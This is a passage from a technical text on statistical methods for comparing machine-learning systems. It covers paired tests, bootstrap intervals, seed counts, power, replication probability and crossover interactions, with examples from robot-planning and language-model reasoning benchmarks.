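Comparing the retrained checkpoint with the released weights gives $\hat\phi = 0.46$ and an interval of 0.5 to 21.2 points. Comparing it with the earlier checkpoint gives $\hat\phi = -0.13$ and an interval of 1.3 to 30.3 points. Because the second correlation is negative, pairing added no precision to that comparison. The earlier checkpoint succeeded on all three goals that the retrained checkpoint failed, but three failures are too few to show that the two tend to fail on different goals.

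Both intervals exclude zero, but both exact p-values are above 0.05. These results are consistent because Newcombe's method is an approximation that is less conservative than the exact test, and here it agrees with the mid-p results. In either case, the data are compatible with anything from a negligible lead to a very large one.

Whether an interval excludes zero also depends on its confidence level. Sujit and colleagues tested whether robot-control models need more than one computation step to generate an action. For one model, the multi-step version succeeded in 74.2% of 400 real-robot trials and the one-step version in 70.5%. The 90% interval for the difference, 0.7 to 6.8 points, excludes zero. McNemar's test gave p = 0.0545, which is below the 10% cut-off that corresponds to a 90% interval but above the usual 5% cut-off.

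### Reporting the discordant counts

In *NeutronGym*, Ding and Do (2026) print the discordant counts, the numbers of tasks that only one of two methods solved, beside their p-values so that readers can see how few tasks a difference may rest on. NeutronGym is a simulated environment in which language models design instruments for neutron scattering. On one family of tasks, Ding and Do compared a model trained by reinforcement learning with a classical search that starts from a formula for the physics. The search solved 81.0% of 300 tasks and the model 76.7%, a gap of 13 tasks. The search alone solved 59, and the model alone solved 46, so p = 0.24. A 13–0 split could have produced the same success rates with p = 0.0002, so readers can't tell the two cases apart from the percentages alone.

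The same paper reports training the model on its own successful attempts. Success fell from 40.3% to 31.3%. The outcome changed on 67 tasks, with 20 newly solved and 47 newly failed (p = 0.0013), so the training did not simply remove abilities.

Readers can sometimes work out how many pairs had different outcomes even when a paper doesn't report it. Sujit and colleagues tested each version 100 times per task on a real robot arm, with matched starting conditions and an experimenter who did not know which version was running. When opening a drawer, one model succeeded 97 times with one step and 81 times with several, and the exact p-value was 3.1 × 10⁻⁵. These results are possible only if the outcomes differed in exactly 16 pairs and the one-step version succeeded in all 16.

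Running more tests raises the chance of a false positive. Sujit and colleagues tested each model on four tasks and corrected for this with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest of the four p-values by four, the next by three, and so on. Ding and Do leave their p-values unadjusted but advise readers to treat only those below 0.001 as confirmatory.

### Tests for scores

When each pair yields two scores, such as two average returns under the same training seed, the experimenter works with the differences. Suppose A beats B by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points on five seeds. There are three common ways to test the average lead of 3 points.

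The *paired t-test* divides the average difference by its estimated standard error. For $k$ differences with average $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s_d$,

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{k}}.$$

The standard deviation $s_d$ is 1.58, the standard error is 0.71 and $t$ is 4.24. The t-distribution with $k-1=4$ degrees of freedom gives p = 0.013 and a 95% interval from 1.0 to 5.0 points. The calculation assumes that the differences are normally distributed, and five differences are too few to check this. The assumption is risky in reinforcement learning, where training can fail badly on an occasional seed.

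The *paired bootstrap* avoids that assumption by treating the observed differences as if they were the whole population. The experimenter randomly draws five differences from the observed five, allowing repeats, and averages them. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval, which here runs from 1.8 to 4.2 points and is about 60% as wide as the t interval. The bootstrap works well with hundreds of goals, but with a handful of seeds its interval tends to be too narrow because it reflects only the variation those seeds happened to show.

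The *sign-flip permutation test* measures how unusual the observed average difference would be if the labels A and B were interchangeable, so that a difference of +3 was as likely to have been −3. The experimenter lists every combination of signs, computes the average for each, and finds the p-value, which is the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Five differences have 32 combinations. If all five are positive and average 3, only all plus and all minus give an average that far from zero, so p = 2/32 = 0.0625. If the smallest difference had been −1 instead of +1, four combinations would have qualified and p would have been 0.125.

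The observed signs and their mirror image always count, so with $k$ seeds the p-value can never be smaller than

$$p_{\min}=\frac{2}{2^k}.$$

| Paired seeds | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.0078 |

The exact McNemar test is the same sign-flipping procedure applied to differences of +1, 0 and −1. Flipping the sign of a zero changes nothing, so only the discordant pairs affect the p-value. Five wins in five discordant goals therefore give the same p-value, 0.0625, as five wins in five seeds.

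When outcomes are scores, the sign-flip test also takes account of the size of each difference. *A First Course in Causal Inference* applies it to Charles Darwin's measurements of 15 pairs of maize plants, one cross-fertilised and one self-fertilised. The cross-fertilised plant was taller in 13 pairs, and by 2.6 inches on average over all 15. Counting only wins and losses gives p = 0.007. The sign-flip test, run over all 32,768 combinations of signs, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.053 because the two losses were large (8.4 and 6 inches). A learning method that usually wins but occasionally fails badly would produce the same pattern. The sizes matter if the question is about average return, but counting signs is enough if the question is which method usually wins.

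The textbook also points out that pairing has a disadvantage in very small experiments. Eight scores can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so an unpaired permutation test with four runs of each method can reach a p-value of 2/70 = 0.029 if every run of one method beats every run of the other. A paired permutation test on four pairs can't get below 0.125.

### Du's protocol and the three-seed limit

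Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, proposes a protocol for testing small gains on a small budget. The experimenter trains the baseline and the new version under the same seeds, tests both on a fixed test set and records the difference for each seed. To claim an improvement, the experimenter needs a bootstrap interval entirely above zero and a sign-flip test with a p-value below 0.05. Du uses the BCa bootstrap, which adjusts the interval for bias and skew.

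Du tried the protocol with three seeds on two image-recognition datasets and one dataset of news headlines. The new versions added standard training techniques that Du expected to improve accuracy by roughly 0.5 to 2 points. In five of the six comparisons the bootstrap interval was above zero, but the protocol accepted none of them. On the headlines, the larger set of changes raised accuracy by 1.03 points, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.20. An unpaired t-test gave p = 0.003, but the sign-flip test gave p = 0.24.

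No result could have passed. With three seeds the smallest possible p-value is 0.25, so a method that raised accuracy from 10% to 100% under every seed would also have failed. (Du's 0.24 is slightly below the minimum because the program sampled sign combinations at random. With only eight combinations, it is easier and more accurate to list them all.)

Du acknowledges that the result follows from the small number of seeds and defends it as a guardrail. That defense has some merit, because papers often present gains of a point or two from a single run, and a rule that forbids strong claims from three seeds would stop some false claims.

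But a cautious test should still accept a result when the evidence is strong enough, and this one cannot. It therefore has no false alarms but also no power, so its rejection of the six gains is not evidence that any of them was spurious. Du's results also don't show that the unpaired t-test was wrong about the headlines, because nobody knows the true effect of those changes. Du also compared the baseline with an identical copy under the same seeds, on the headlines and one of the image datasets, and found differences of exactly zero. This confirms that the training runs were repeatable, but measuring false alarms would have required giving the copies different seeds.

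The bootstrap interval has the opposite weakness, because with three differences it excludes zero too easily. Each resample draws three differences with replacement from the three observed, so the smallest comes up all three times in 1 of 27 resamples, or 3.7%. Since that is more than 2.5%, the lower end of an ordinary 95% bootstrap interval is the smallest difference, and likewise the upper end is the largest. The interval excludes zero whenever all three differences have the same sign, which happens a quarter of the time by chance alone. Du's BCa adjustment moves the ends somewhat but cannot add information to the three differences. Du's five positive intervals are therefore weaker evidence than "95%" suggests.

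Du expects the protocol to detect moderate effects with five or more seeds. With exactly five, however, the smallest possible two-sided p-value from the sign-flip test is 0.0625, so significance at the 0.05 level requires at least six. An experimenter who commits in advance to testing only whether A is better can halve the minimum p-value, to 0.031 with five seeds and 0.125 with three. With three seeds, reporting all three differences and a t interval, along with the assumption behind the interval, is more informative than claiming significance from the sign-flip test.

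### Pooling episodes from several training seeds

Three seeds tested on 100 goals each provide 300 paired episodes, but putting them all into one McNemar test may be a mistake. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Training seed | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | +15 points |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | +4 points |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | −1 point |
| Pooled | 41 | 23 | +6 points |

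The pooled test gives p ≈ 0.03. A paired t-test on the three leads gives p = 0.33, and the sign-flip test gives 0.5. Most of A's advantage comes from one pair of training runs, and the pooled test treats that pair's 100 episodes as if they came from 100 separate training runs. If seed 1 produced an unusually good copy of A, A has an advantage in all of those episodes.

The resulting error can be large. For example, two equally good methods might have success rates that vary between seeds by 6.6 points, as in the Cube task, and sharing a seed might not make their scores similar. If three pairs of checkpoints attempt the same 400 goals and disagree on a fifth of them, the pooled calculation gives a standard error of about 1.3 points, but the true standard error is at least 5.5. A test at the 5% level would then find a "significant" difference about 65% of the time. Adding goals raises this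 false positive rate, because the calculated standard error shrinks while the variation between seeds stays the same.

In Ding and Do's results, for example, two copies of the same model, trained with the same recipe but different seeds, solved 76.7% and 69.0% of the 300 tasks. A paired test between them gave p = 0.025. If the copies had been labelled "method A" and "method B", this would have looked like an improvement of nearly 8 points. The test is valid evidence that the checkpoints differ, but the same method produced both. The paper's main claim is much safer, because both copies beat the untrained model, which solved 11.3% of the tasks, by more than 57 points.

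Averaging the seeds' results within each goal, as *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* does, prevents the experimenter from counting the same goal three times. Resampling only the goals afterwards still treats the three trained models as fixed, so the interval applies to those models. To draw a conclusion about the method, the experimenter has to resample the seeds as well:

1. For each training seed and goal, record A's score minus B's.
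2. Draw as many seeds as there were in the experiment, allowing repeats.
3. Draw a new list of goals in the same way. If all seeds faced the same goals, use one list for all of them. If each seed had its own goals, draw a separate list within each seed.
4. Average the differences over the drawn seeds and goals.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the averages.

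If the two methods did not share seeds, step 2 draws A's and B's seeds separately. In the example above, the resulting interval extends below zero because some draws contain mostly seeds 2 and 3.

This bootstrap still has the small-sample weakness described earlier, since three seeds can form only ten different combinations. With so few seeds, a t interval on the per-seed averages usually gives a more realistic range, although it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of goals when all seeds share them. With one checkpoint per method, as in Singh's comparisons, there are no seeds to resample.

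## How many goals and seeds a comparison or replication needs

Suppose the running example's percentages are exactly right for two checkpoints. A alone solves 13% of goals, B alone solves 7%, and they agree on the other 80%, so A is better by 6 points. A second laboratory that repeats the comparison with the same checkpoints and settings but a fresh draw of goals will sometimes find B ahead.

Each new goal is discordant with probability 0.2, and A wins a discordant goal with probability 0.65. If $W_k$ is the number that A wins out of $k$ discordant goals, the probability that B leads after $n$ goals is

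$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,0.2^{k}\,0.8^{\,n-k}\;\Pr\!\big[W_k<k/2\big].$$

With 10 goals, B leads 21% of the time and the two tie 27% of the time, so the better checkpoint leads in barely half of replications. With 50 goals, B still leads 13% of the time and the two tie 8% of the time. Two laboratories that each run 50 goals will find opposite checkpoints ahead about one time in five, so a reversal between studies of this size is weak evidence that anything changed.

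### Sample size for paired goals

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size, and experimenters usually aim for 80%. A two-sided test at the 5% level calls a lead significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Estimates scatter around the true lead $\delta$, and 80% of them land above $\delta$ minus 0.84 standard errors. The test therefore has 80% power when $\delta$ is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. With a variance of $V$ per pair, the standard error is $\sqrt{V/n}$, which gives

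$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{7.85\,V}{\delta^2}.$$

In the running example, $V$ is 0.196 with shared goals and 0.496 with separate ones. Detecting a 6-point lead takes about 430 paired goals, or about 1,080 separate goals for each system. The exact McNemar test is more conservative and needs roughly 35 more pairs.

Since $V$ nearly equals the share of discordant goals, an experimenter can plan using only the lead worth detecting and how often the systems disagree.

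| True lead | Disagree on 10% of goals | Disagree on 20% | Disagree on 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 70 | 150 | 310 |
| 6 points | 210 | 430 | 860 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,740 | 3,480 |

Detecting a lead half as large takes about four times as many goals. The experimenter has to fix the number of goals in advance, unless the plan includes a sequential rule that accounts for repeated looks at the data.

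A pilot can give a rough estimate of the disagreement rate. In the running example, a 50-goal pilot usually yields 4 to 16 discordant pairs, which implies that anywhere from about 170 to 690 goals are needed to detect a 6-point lead. Planning for the upper part of that range is safer.

The pilot should not be used to estimate the lead itself. FORRT's *Execution of Replications*, a handbook chapter on repeating other researchers' studies, warns that effect sizes from small pilots are too imprecise for this. When the units are seeds, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) uses a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate the standard deviation of the difference, and the experimenter chooses the smallest improvement that would matter. Even the standard deviation is uncertain. With ten seeds and normally distributed differences, its 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times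 the estimate, so the number of seeds required could be anywhere from half to more than three times the calculated number.

### Errors of sign and magnitude

An underpowered study usually finds nothing significant. When it does find a significant effect, the estimate is too large, because only an unusually large estimate could have reached significance. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, describe this with two quantities besides power, both defined over hypothetical repetitions of the same study, given an assumed true effect.

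- The Type S (sign) error rate is the probability that an estimate has the wrong sign, given that it is significant.
- The exaggeration ratio, or expected Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the size of the true effect.

Here is how the running example behaves, with power and the average significant lead taken from the normal approximation.

| Paired goals | B ahead | Power | Average size of a significant lead | Exaggeration ratio |
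|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13% | 16% | 15.6 points | 2.6 |
| 100 | 7% | 27% | 11.4 points | 1.9 |
| 200 | 2% | 48% | 8.6 points | 1.4 |
| 430 | 0.2% | 80% | 6.7 points | 1.1 |

A laboratory might run 50 goals, find a statistically significant 15-point lead for A, and publish it. If a second laboratory repeats the study at the same size, the expected lead is 6 points, with a 16% chance of a significant result and a 13% chance that B comes out ahead. The second laboratory will probably report a failure to replicate, even though A is better and neither laboratory made a mistake.

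Significant results with the wrong sign are rarer, at about 1% of all significant results in this example with 50 goals. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power, and sign errors below about 10%.

Their main example has a large sample and a tiny effect. A survey of 2,972 people found that the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, against 48% for everyone else (p = 0.015). Research on birth ratios suggests that any real difference would be well under 1 percentage point. Even if it were a full point, a statistically significant result from that survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the size of the difference eightfold on average. A comparison of two nearly identical training methods can have the same problem, even with thousands of episodes.

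These calculations depend on the assumed true effect. Gelman and Carlin insist that this assumption come from outside the study, because using the observed lead would carry its exaggeration into the calculation. For a learned system, it might be based on the gains that similar changes produced in larger comparisons. If there is no such evidence, the experimenter can repeat the calculation for several plausible effect sizes.

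Some researchers doubt that the two error rates belong in routine practice. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* favors testing against a minimum effect of interest and reporting either a bias-adjusted estimate or the critical effect size (the smallest estimate that would reach significance). *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool* (2025) quotes Gelman describing the calculations as fundamentally of "rhetorical value" for designing studies and interpreting results.

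The critical effect size is easier to compute. On 50 paired goals, the smallest significant split is 5–0 under the mid-p test and 6–0 under the exact test, or leads of 10 and 12 points. If A's true lead is 6 points, the experimenter therefore knows before running anything that a significant result in A's favour must overstate it by at least two-thirds. Both sides agree that significance in a small study inflates the estimate, so their argument is mostly about which number to report.

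### The probability that a significant result replicates

A result with a p-value of 0.04 may fail to replicate. Berrar (2024), in *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, worked out how likely such a result is to replicate when the experiment compares two classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories. Berrar counts a result as replicated if an exact repeat on new data from the same population is again significant in the same direction.

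The simplest formula counts wins. If A beats B on $x$ of $N$ datasets, the estimated probability that A wins any one dataset is $\hat\theta=x/N$. Let $s$ be the smallest number of wins that is significant. The estimated replication probability is

$$\hat P=\sum_{i=s}^{N}\binom{N}{i}\hat\theta^{\,i}(1-\hat\theta)^{N-i}.$$

On 44 datasets, 29 is the smallest number of wins that is significant, with p = 0.0488. The formula gives 57% for this result. A Bayesian version replaces $\hat\theta$ with $(x+1)/(N+2)$, which pulls the estimate slightly towards one half. It gives 53%.

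Berrar also derives formulas for tests that use the sizes of the differences. For the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, the estimate at the 5% level is

$$\hat P=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96-Z}{\hat s}\right),$$

where $Z$ is the observed test statistic, $\hat s$ is its standard deviation estimated by bootstrap, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For cross-validation, which repeatedly splits one dataset into training and test parts, the formula applies the same idea to a t-statistic. It treats the observed $t$ as the true centre and computes the chance that a new one exceeds the cut-off.

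The Wilcoxon formula shows why a p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence that a result will replicate. If the observed statistic is at the cut-off and the true effect equals the observed one, a repeat is equally likely to fall on either side, so the replication probability is about one half.

Berrar checked the formulas by simulation. In one set of experiments, two classifiers were compared on 20 synthetic datasets, and Berrar repeated the comparison 1,000 times. On average, one classifier won on about 15 datasets, which gives p = 0.041. The result was significant in 53.7% of the repetitions, while the binomial formula predicted 62% and the Bayesian formula 52%.

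Berrar recommends a p-value of about 0.003 for a 95% probability of replication. That figure depends on the tests and sample sizes in the study, and it is too lenient for a comparison over hundreds of paired goals. With that many goals, the test statistic is close to normal with a standard deviation of 1, so it has to reach 1.96 + 1.64 = 3.6, which corresponds to p ≈ 0.0003. In the running example, 400 goals would typically give a split of 52 to 28, with p ≈ 0.01 and a replication probability of about three in four. A 95% probability would require a split of about 56 to 24.

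A single study gives a very imprecise estimate of the replication probability. For the 29 wins, Berrar's 95% interval runs from 2.5% to 98.9%. The formulas also treat the observed effect as the true one, which is too optimistic for results that were noticed or published because they were significant. Berrar acknowledges that the original experiment has to be typical. For a selected result with a p-value just under 0.05, even 57% is probably too high.

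### Judging a failed replication

A replication with just enough goals to detect the original lead will have too little power if that lead was overestimated. Simonsohn (2013), in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size*, shows that if researchers publish only significant results and the original studies had 50% power, replications designed for 80% power actually have 51%. The shortfall is larger in the running example because its original study was so small. A replicator who believes the typical significant lead from 50 goals, 15.6 points, will calculate that about 60 goals are enough, but 60 goals give about 18% power to detect the true lead of 6 points.

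If the replication then finds nothing significant, it may have been too noisy to detect the effect, or it may show that the effect is much smaller than the original study implied. Simonsohn's test in *Small telescopes* (2015) distinguishes these cases by checking whether the original study could have detected an effect as small as the one the replication supports. The title compares the original study to a small telescope, through which an astronomer probably did not see an object that a larger telescope shows to be very faint.

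The test takes three steps.

1. Find the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. Under the normal approximation it is 1.53 of the original study's standard errors. For 50 paired goals with a standard error of 6.3 points, it is about 9.6 points.
2. Run the replication and compute a one-sided 95% upper limit for the true lead.
3. If the upper limit is below the effect from step 1, conclude that the original study was too small to provide reliable evidence for its claim. If it is above, the replication has not settled the matter.

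A replication on another 50 goals would be inconclusive even if it ended in an exact tie, because its upper limit would be about 10.3 points, above the threshold of 9.6. With 125 goals, the standard error falls to about 4.0 points. A lead of 1 point would then have an upper limit of about 7.5, below the threshold, and the original study would fail the test.

The 125 goals come from Simonsohn's rule of thumb of using 2.5 times the original sample. This gives about 80% power to reject the benchmark effect when the true effect is zero, whatever lead the original study reported. FORRT considers 80% too low for a conclusion that may discredit a true finding and recommends 4.5 times the original sample, or 225 goals here, for 95% power. For measures with no convenient formula for the power and the intervals, *Performing Small-Telescopes Analysis by Resampling* estimates both by resampling.

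A result can fail this test even when the systems differ. In the running example, A is 6 points better, yet a 125-goal replication would give the verdict "too small" about 23% of the time. That verdict would be correct. The original laboratory was right that A is better, but its data were poor evidence for this because 50 goals gave it only a 16% chance of detecting a 6-point lead.

A replication of a claim about training methods needs about 2.5 times as many seeds as the original study, so a study with five seeds per method needs a replication with about 13. Testing the same five checkpoints on 2.5 times as many goals does not meet this requirement.

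### Seeds against goals

So far A and B have been fixed checkpoints. If they are methods, a new pair of training runs brings a new true difference. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of that difference between seeds, and let $v$ be the variance from goal to goal within one pair of checkpoints. With $k$ paired seeds, each tested on its own $m$ goals, the variance of the average difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D)=\frac{\tau^2}{k}+\frac{v}{k\,m}.$$

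If all seeds share one list of goals, adding seeds shrinks only part of the second term, because A has an advantage on some goals whichever seed it was trained with.

With $\tau$ = 5 points and the running example's $v$ of 0.196, one seed tested on 400 goals has a standard error of 5.5 points, and adding more goals cannot bring it below 5. Spreading the 400 episodes over ten seeds reduces it to 2.7.

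A standard deviation of 5 points for the difference between two methods is not a pessimistic assumption. In *Beyond Success Rates*, the average variances for four robot and navigation tasks correspond to standard deviations of 5.0 to 6.6 points for a single method. If two such methods are run on unrelated seeds, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 7 to 9 points. To reduce that to 5, pairing must produce a correlation of about 0.5 or more between the two methods' results.

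The number of paired seeds for 80% power follows from the earlier formula, with about two seeds added because the standard deviation has to be estimated from few runs:

$$k\approx\frac{7.85\,(\tau^2+v/m)}{\delta^2}+2.$$

| Goals per seed | Paired seeds to detect a 6-point lead | Episodes per method |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 800 |
| 100 | 12 | 1,200 |
| 400 | 9 | 3,600 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 80,000 |

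If one training run takes as much compute as $c$ test episodes, the most efficient number of goals per seed is $\sqrt{c\,v}/\tau$, or about 280 when $c$ = 1,000. Testing usually takes little enough compute to justify a few hundred goals per checkpoint, but beyond that the compute is better spent on another seed.

The number of seeds limits how small a lead a comparison can reliably detect. With 400 goals per seed and a t-test on the per-seed differences, three paired seeds have 80% power only if the true lead is at least about 18 points. With the same power, five seeds can detect a lead of about 9 points, ten about 5.5 and twenty about 3.6. A three-seed study is therefore reasonable when the expected gain is very large, but nearly useless for the gains of a few points that many papers report.

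These figures all assume roughly normal differences. In the DQN example with occasional failed runs, Patterson and colleagues needed about 20 runs for bootstrap intervals that reflected the variation, and 30 for an accurate average. Even when all runs agree, they can miss less common outcomes. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calculates that when none of eight training runs succeeds, the success rate could still be as high as 37%.

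### Seed counts in practice

Researchers have known about the problem in deep reinforcement learning since at least 2018. That year, Henderson and colleagues trained ten agents with one algorithm and identical settings, then averaged them in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. Also in 2018, Colas and colleagues used power analyses to choose the number of seeds.

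Agarwal and colleagues (2021) recommended that researchers who can do only a handful of runs report intervals instead of bare averages and use the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores before averaging. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), several well-known improvements on a set of Atari games vanished or reversed once Agarwal and colleagues accounted for the uncertainty.

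The interquartile mean can discard failed runs when it is applied to a single task. Some of Patterson and colleagues' DQN agents learned to jump off a cliff in every episode, and the interquartile mean would have dropped those agents from the score. They find it more useful across collections of tasks, where a few trivial or impossible games would otherwise dominate the average.

Recent estimates of how many seeds are enough vary widely, mainly because the amount of noise varies. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives seed counts for an unpaired comparison of two methods. The counts correspond to a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain about 99. Pairing the runs would roughly halve these numbers if the paired scores had a correlation of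 0.5.

To decide how many seeds to use, Reveron-Fonseca first measured the noise across 30 paired seeds, comparing an agent with memory to one without in a small grid world. About ten paired seeds are enough to detect a 10-point gap in final success, and the same formula gives about 40 for a 5-point gap. Detecting the 10-point gap takes about a hundred seeds if the experimenter records only whether each run "acquired" the task, by passing a threshold twice in a row. Random variation in the test episodes accounts for 76% of the variance in that yes-or-no verdict, because a run close to the threshold can pass or fail by luck. Recording the success rate instead avoids most of those runs without extra work.

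A narrow confidence interval from three seeds can be due to chance. *CRAX* ran 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and examined how wide its confidence intervals would have been with fewer. Averaged over tasks, the width fell from about 90% with 2 seeds to 40% with 3 and 22% with 5. But on two tasks, the interval from 3 seeds was narrower than the one from all 20, because the first three runs happened to agree more closely than the full set. *CRAX* used ten seeds for its main results, which left intervals of about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest.

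Text generation is another source of randomness in language models, and papers often use "seed" for that too. An evaluation seed changes only the text a fixed model generates during a test.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this kind of noise by running each model and set-up ten times on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and scores still varied when the models always chose the most likely word. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the formula for unpaired comparisons requires 9 runs of each system to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. The common practice of running each system once can't support a claim of a 2- or 3-point difference.

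The noise is much larger when the test is short. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine small reasoning models with 20 evaluation seeds each. AIME'24, a benchmark taken from a school mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. They report that scores on AIME'24 and a 40-problem benchmark varied by 5 to 15 points between seeds, and they recommend at least ten evaluation seeds for tests of this size.

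They then re-evaluated published models under the same conditions. Several groups had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 further with reinforcement learning. The original model averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 over ten seeds. The three versions of Open-RS, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. Of the variants built on that model, only DeepScaleR was clearly better across benchmarks, with 37.0% on AIME'24.

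Chance may not be the only reason for the missing gains. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that hardware, prompt wording and the limit on answer length changed scores, so some of the original gains may reflect a change in what was measured. In the same study, reinforcement learning often produced large gains when it started from a base model without earlier training in reasoning. One method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 51.7% to 73.5% on a benchmark of 500 problems.

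Ten evaluation seeds make the average on these 30 problems more precise but do not add problems. A variant called STILL-3 scored 34.7% on AIME'24, 6 points above the original model. Hochlehnert and colleagues count it among the models with no significant improvement, although an ordinary t-test on the two sets of ten runs, which treats the 30 problems as fixed, would give p ≈ 0.02. On the 30 problems from the following year's competition, STILL-3 led by 1.7 points.

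## When the sign differs between easy and hard goals

Testing more goals and seeds makes an average more precise, but the average can still hide that one system is better on easy goals and the other on hard ones. Among Singh's TwoRoom checkpoints, the retrained one did best and an earlier one did worst when the goal was 25 recorded steps from the start. When Singh placed the goal 100 steps away and kept the 50-step limit, that earlier checkpoint did best by a wide margin.

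### Near and far goals in TwoRoom

The table gives results for the three checkpoints and a control that acts at random. Each percentage comes from 50 episodes, and all the systems in a column attempted the same 50. Prediction error is the model's one-step-ahead error divided by the error from assuming that nothing moves.

| | Prediction error | Near goals, 50 steps | Far goals, 50 steps | Far goals, 150 steps | Final distance from far goals, 50 steps |
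|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% | 40.5 units |
| Released weights | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% | 122.5 units |
| Retrained checkpoint | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% | 116.6 units |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% | 111.1 units |

Checkpoints that predict better also plan better on near goals, but on far goals the earlier checkpoint plans best despite being the worst predictor. Of the 19 far goals that only one of the earlier and retrained checkpoints reached within 50 steps, the earlier checkpoint reached 18 (p = 0.00008 by the exact McNemar test). In the same comparison with the released weights, it reached 23 of 25 (p = 0.00002). The data don't show a clear difference between the retrained checkpoint and the released weights on far goals (p = 0.29).

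Fifty steps is a tight limit for a goal that the recorded run took 100 steps to reach, but the 150-step results count against the explanation that slow planners ran out of time. The extra steps raised the earlier checkpoint's success by 26 points, but the retrained checkpoint's by only 6 and the released weights' by 2.

Those two checkpoints were overshooting. After 50 steps they were on average farther from the goal than the random control, in an arena about 192 units across. They could make long trips. The retrained checkpoint, for example, reached one goal 173 units away in 45 steps. Singh suggests that a more accurate model draws a sharper contrast between good and bad action sequences, which leads the search to choose nearly the largest movements available, while a less accurate model would lead to more moderate movements. Singh did not test this explanation. The length of the input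 history could be responsible instead, because both overshooting checkpoints take three frames and the earlier checkpoint takes one.

In a follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) compared the distance CEM minimises, which is between the model's codes for two images, with the true distance in the arena. For the retrained checkpoint, the average code distance rises from 15.9 for positions within 20 units of each other to 20.6 at 80 to 100 units. It then levels off and falls to 19.9 beyond 150 units. A planner far from its goal can therefore improve its score by moving away from it.

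Singh replaced only this score with a small network that estimates how many steps separate two images. The retrained checkpoint's success on far goals within 50 steps rose from 20% to 92%, with 37 wins and 1 loss against the old score. On near goals, it rose from 94% to 98%. With the new score, the retrained checkpoint does better at both distances than the earlier checkpoint did with the old score, but this is not a like-for-like comparison because Singh did not test the earlier checkpoint with the new score.

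The follow-up also includes a fourth checkpoint, which reached 66% of far goals in 150 steps with the old score. The follow-up lists a one-frame history for this checkpoint, but the first paper lists three frames. If the first paper is right, a three-frame history does not by itself cause the overshoot.

The two sets of goals also differ in more than distance. A recorded run can supply a goal 100 frames ahead only if it lasted the maximum 101 frames, and in 98.5% of such runs the policy that recorded the data never reached its own target. The far goals therefore come from an unusual set of runs, and the change of winner may not be due to distance alone. The comparison between the two checkpoints is still fair, because both faced the same far goals.

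### Testing for an interaction and for a reversal

Singh tested each set of goals separately but did not test the change between them. The calculations below test that change using the published wins and losses.

The retrained checkpoint leads the earlier one by 16 points on near goals (11 wins, 3 losses) and trails by 34 on far goals (1 win, 18 losses). The formula for paired differences gives standard errors of 7.1 and 7.3 points. If the two sets of goals are independent, the interaction is

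$$16-(-34)=50\ \text{points},\qquad \text{with standard error}\ \sqrt{7.1^2+7.3^2}\approx 10.2\ \text{points}.$$

The 95% interval runs from about 30 to 70 points, so chance is a very poor explanation for the change.

That does not yet establish a reversal, because leads of 60 and 10 points would produce the same interaction with one winner throughout. For a reversal, the data have to support each sign separately. Gail and Simon published the standard test in 1985, for medical trials in which one treatment might be better for some patients and worse for others. They called this a qualitative or crossover interaction. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the leads in the two slices, each divided by its standard error. In the two-slice version given by Hudson and Shojaie (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine*, the test statistic is

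$$T=\min(z_1^2,\,z_2^2)\ \text{if the signs differ, and 0 otherwise},$$

and when the signs differ the p-value is half the probability that a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom exceeds $T$.

This is the same as testing each sign with a one-sided test and keeping the larger p-value. One-sided tests are enough because the hardest case to rule out is a clear lead for A in one slice and a tie in the other. A false reversal then requires the tied slice to favour B strongly by chance, which happens in only one tail of the distribution.

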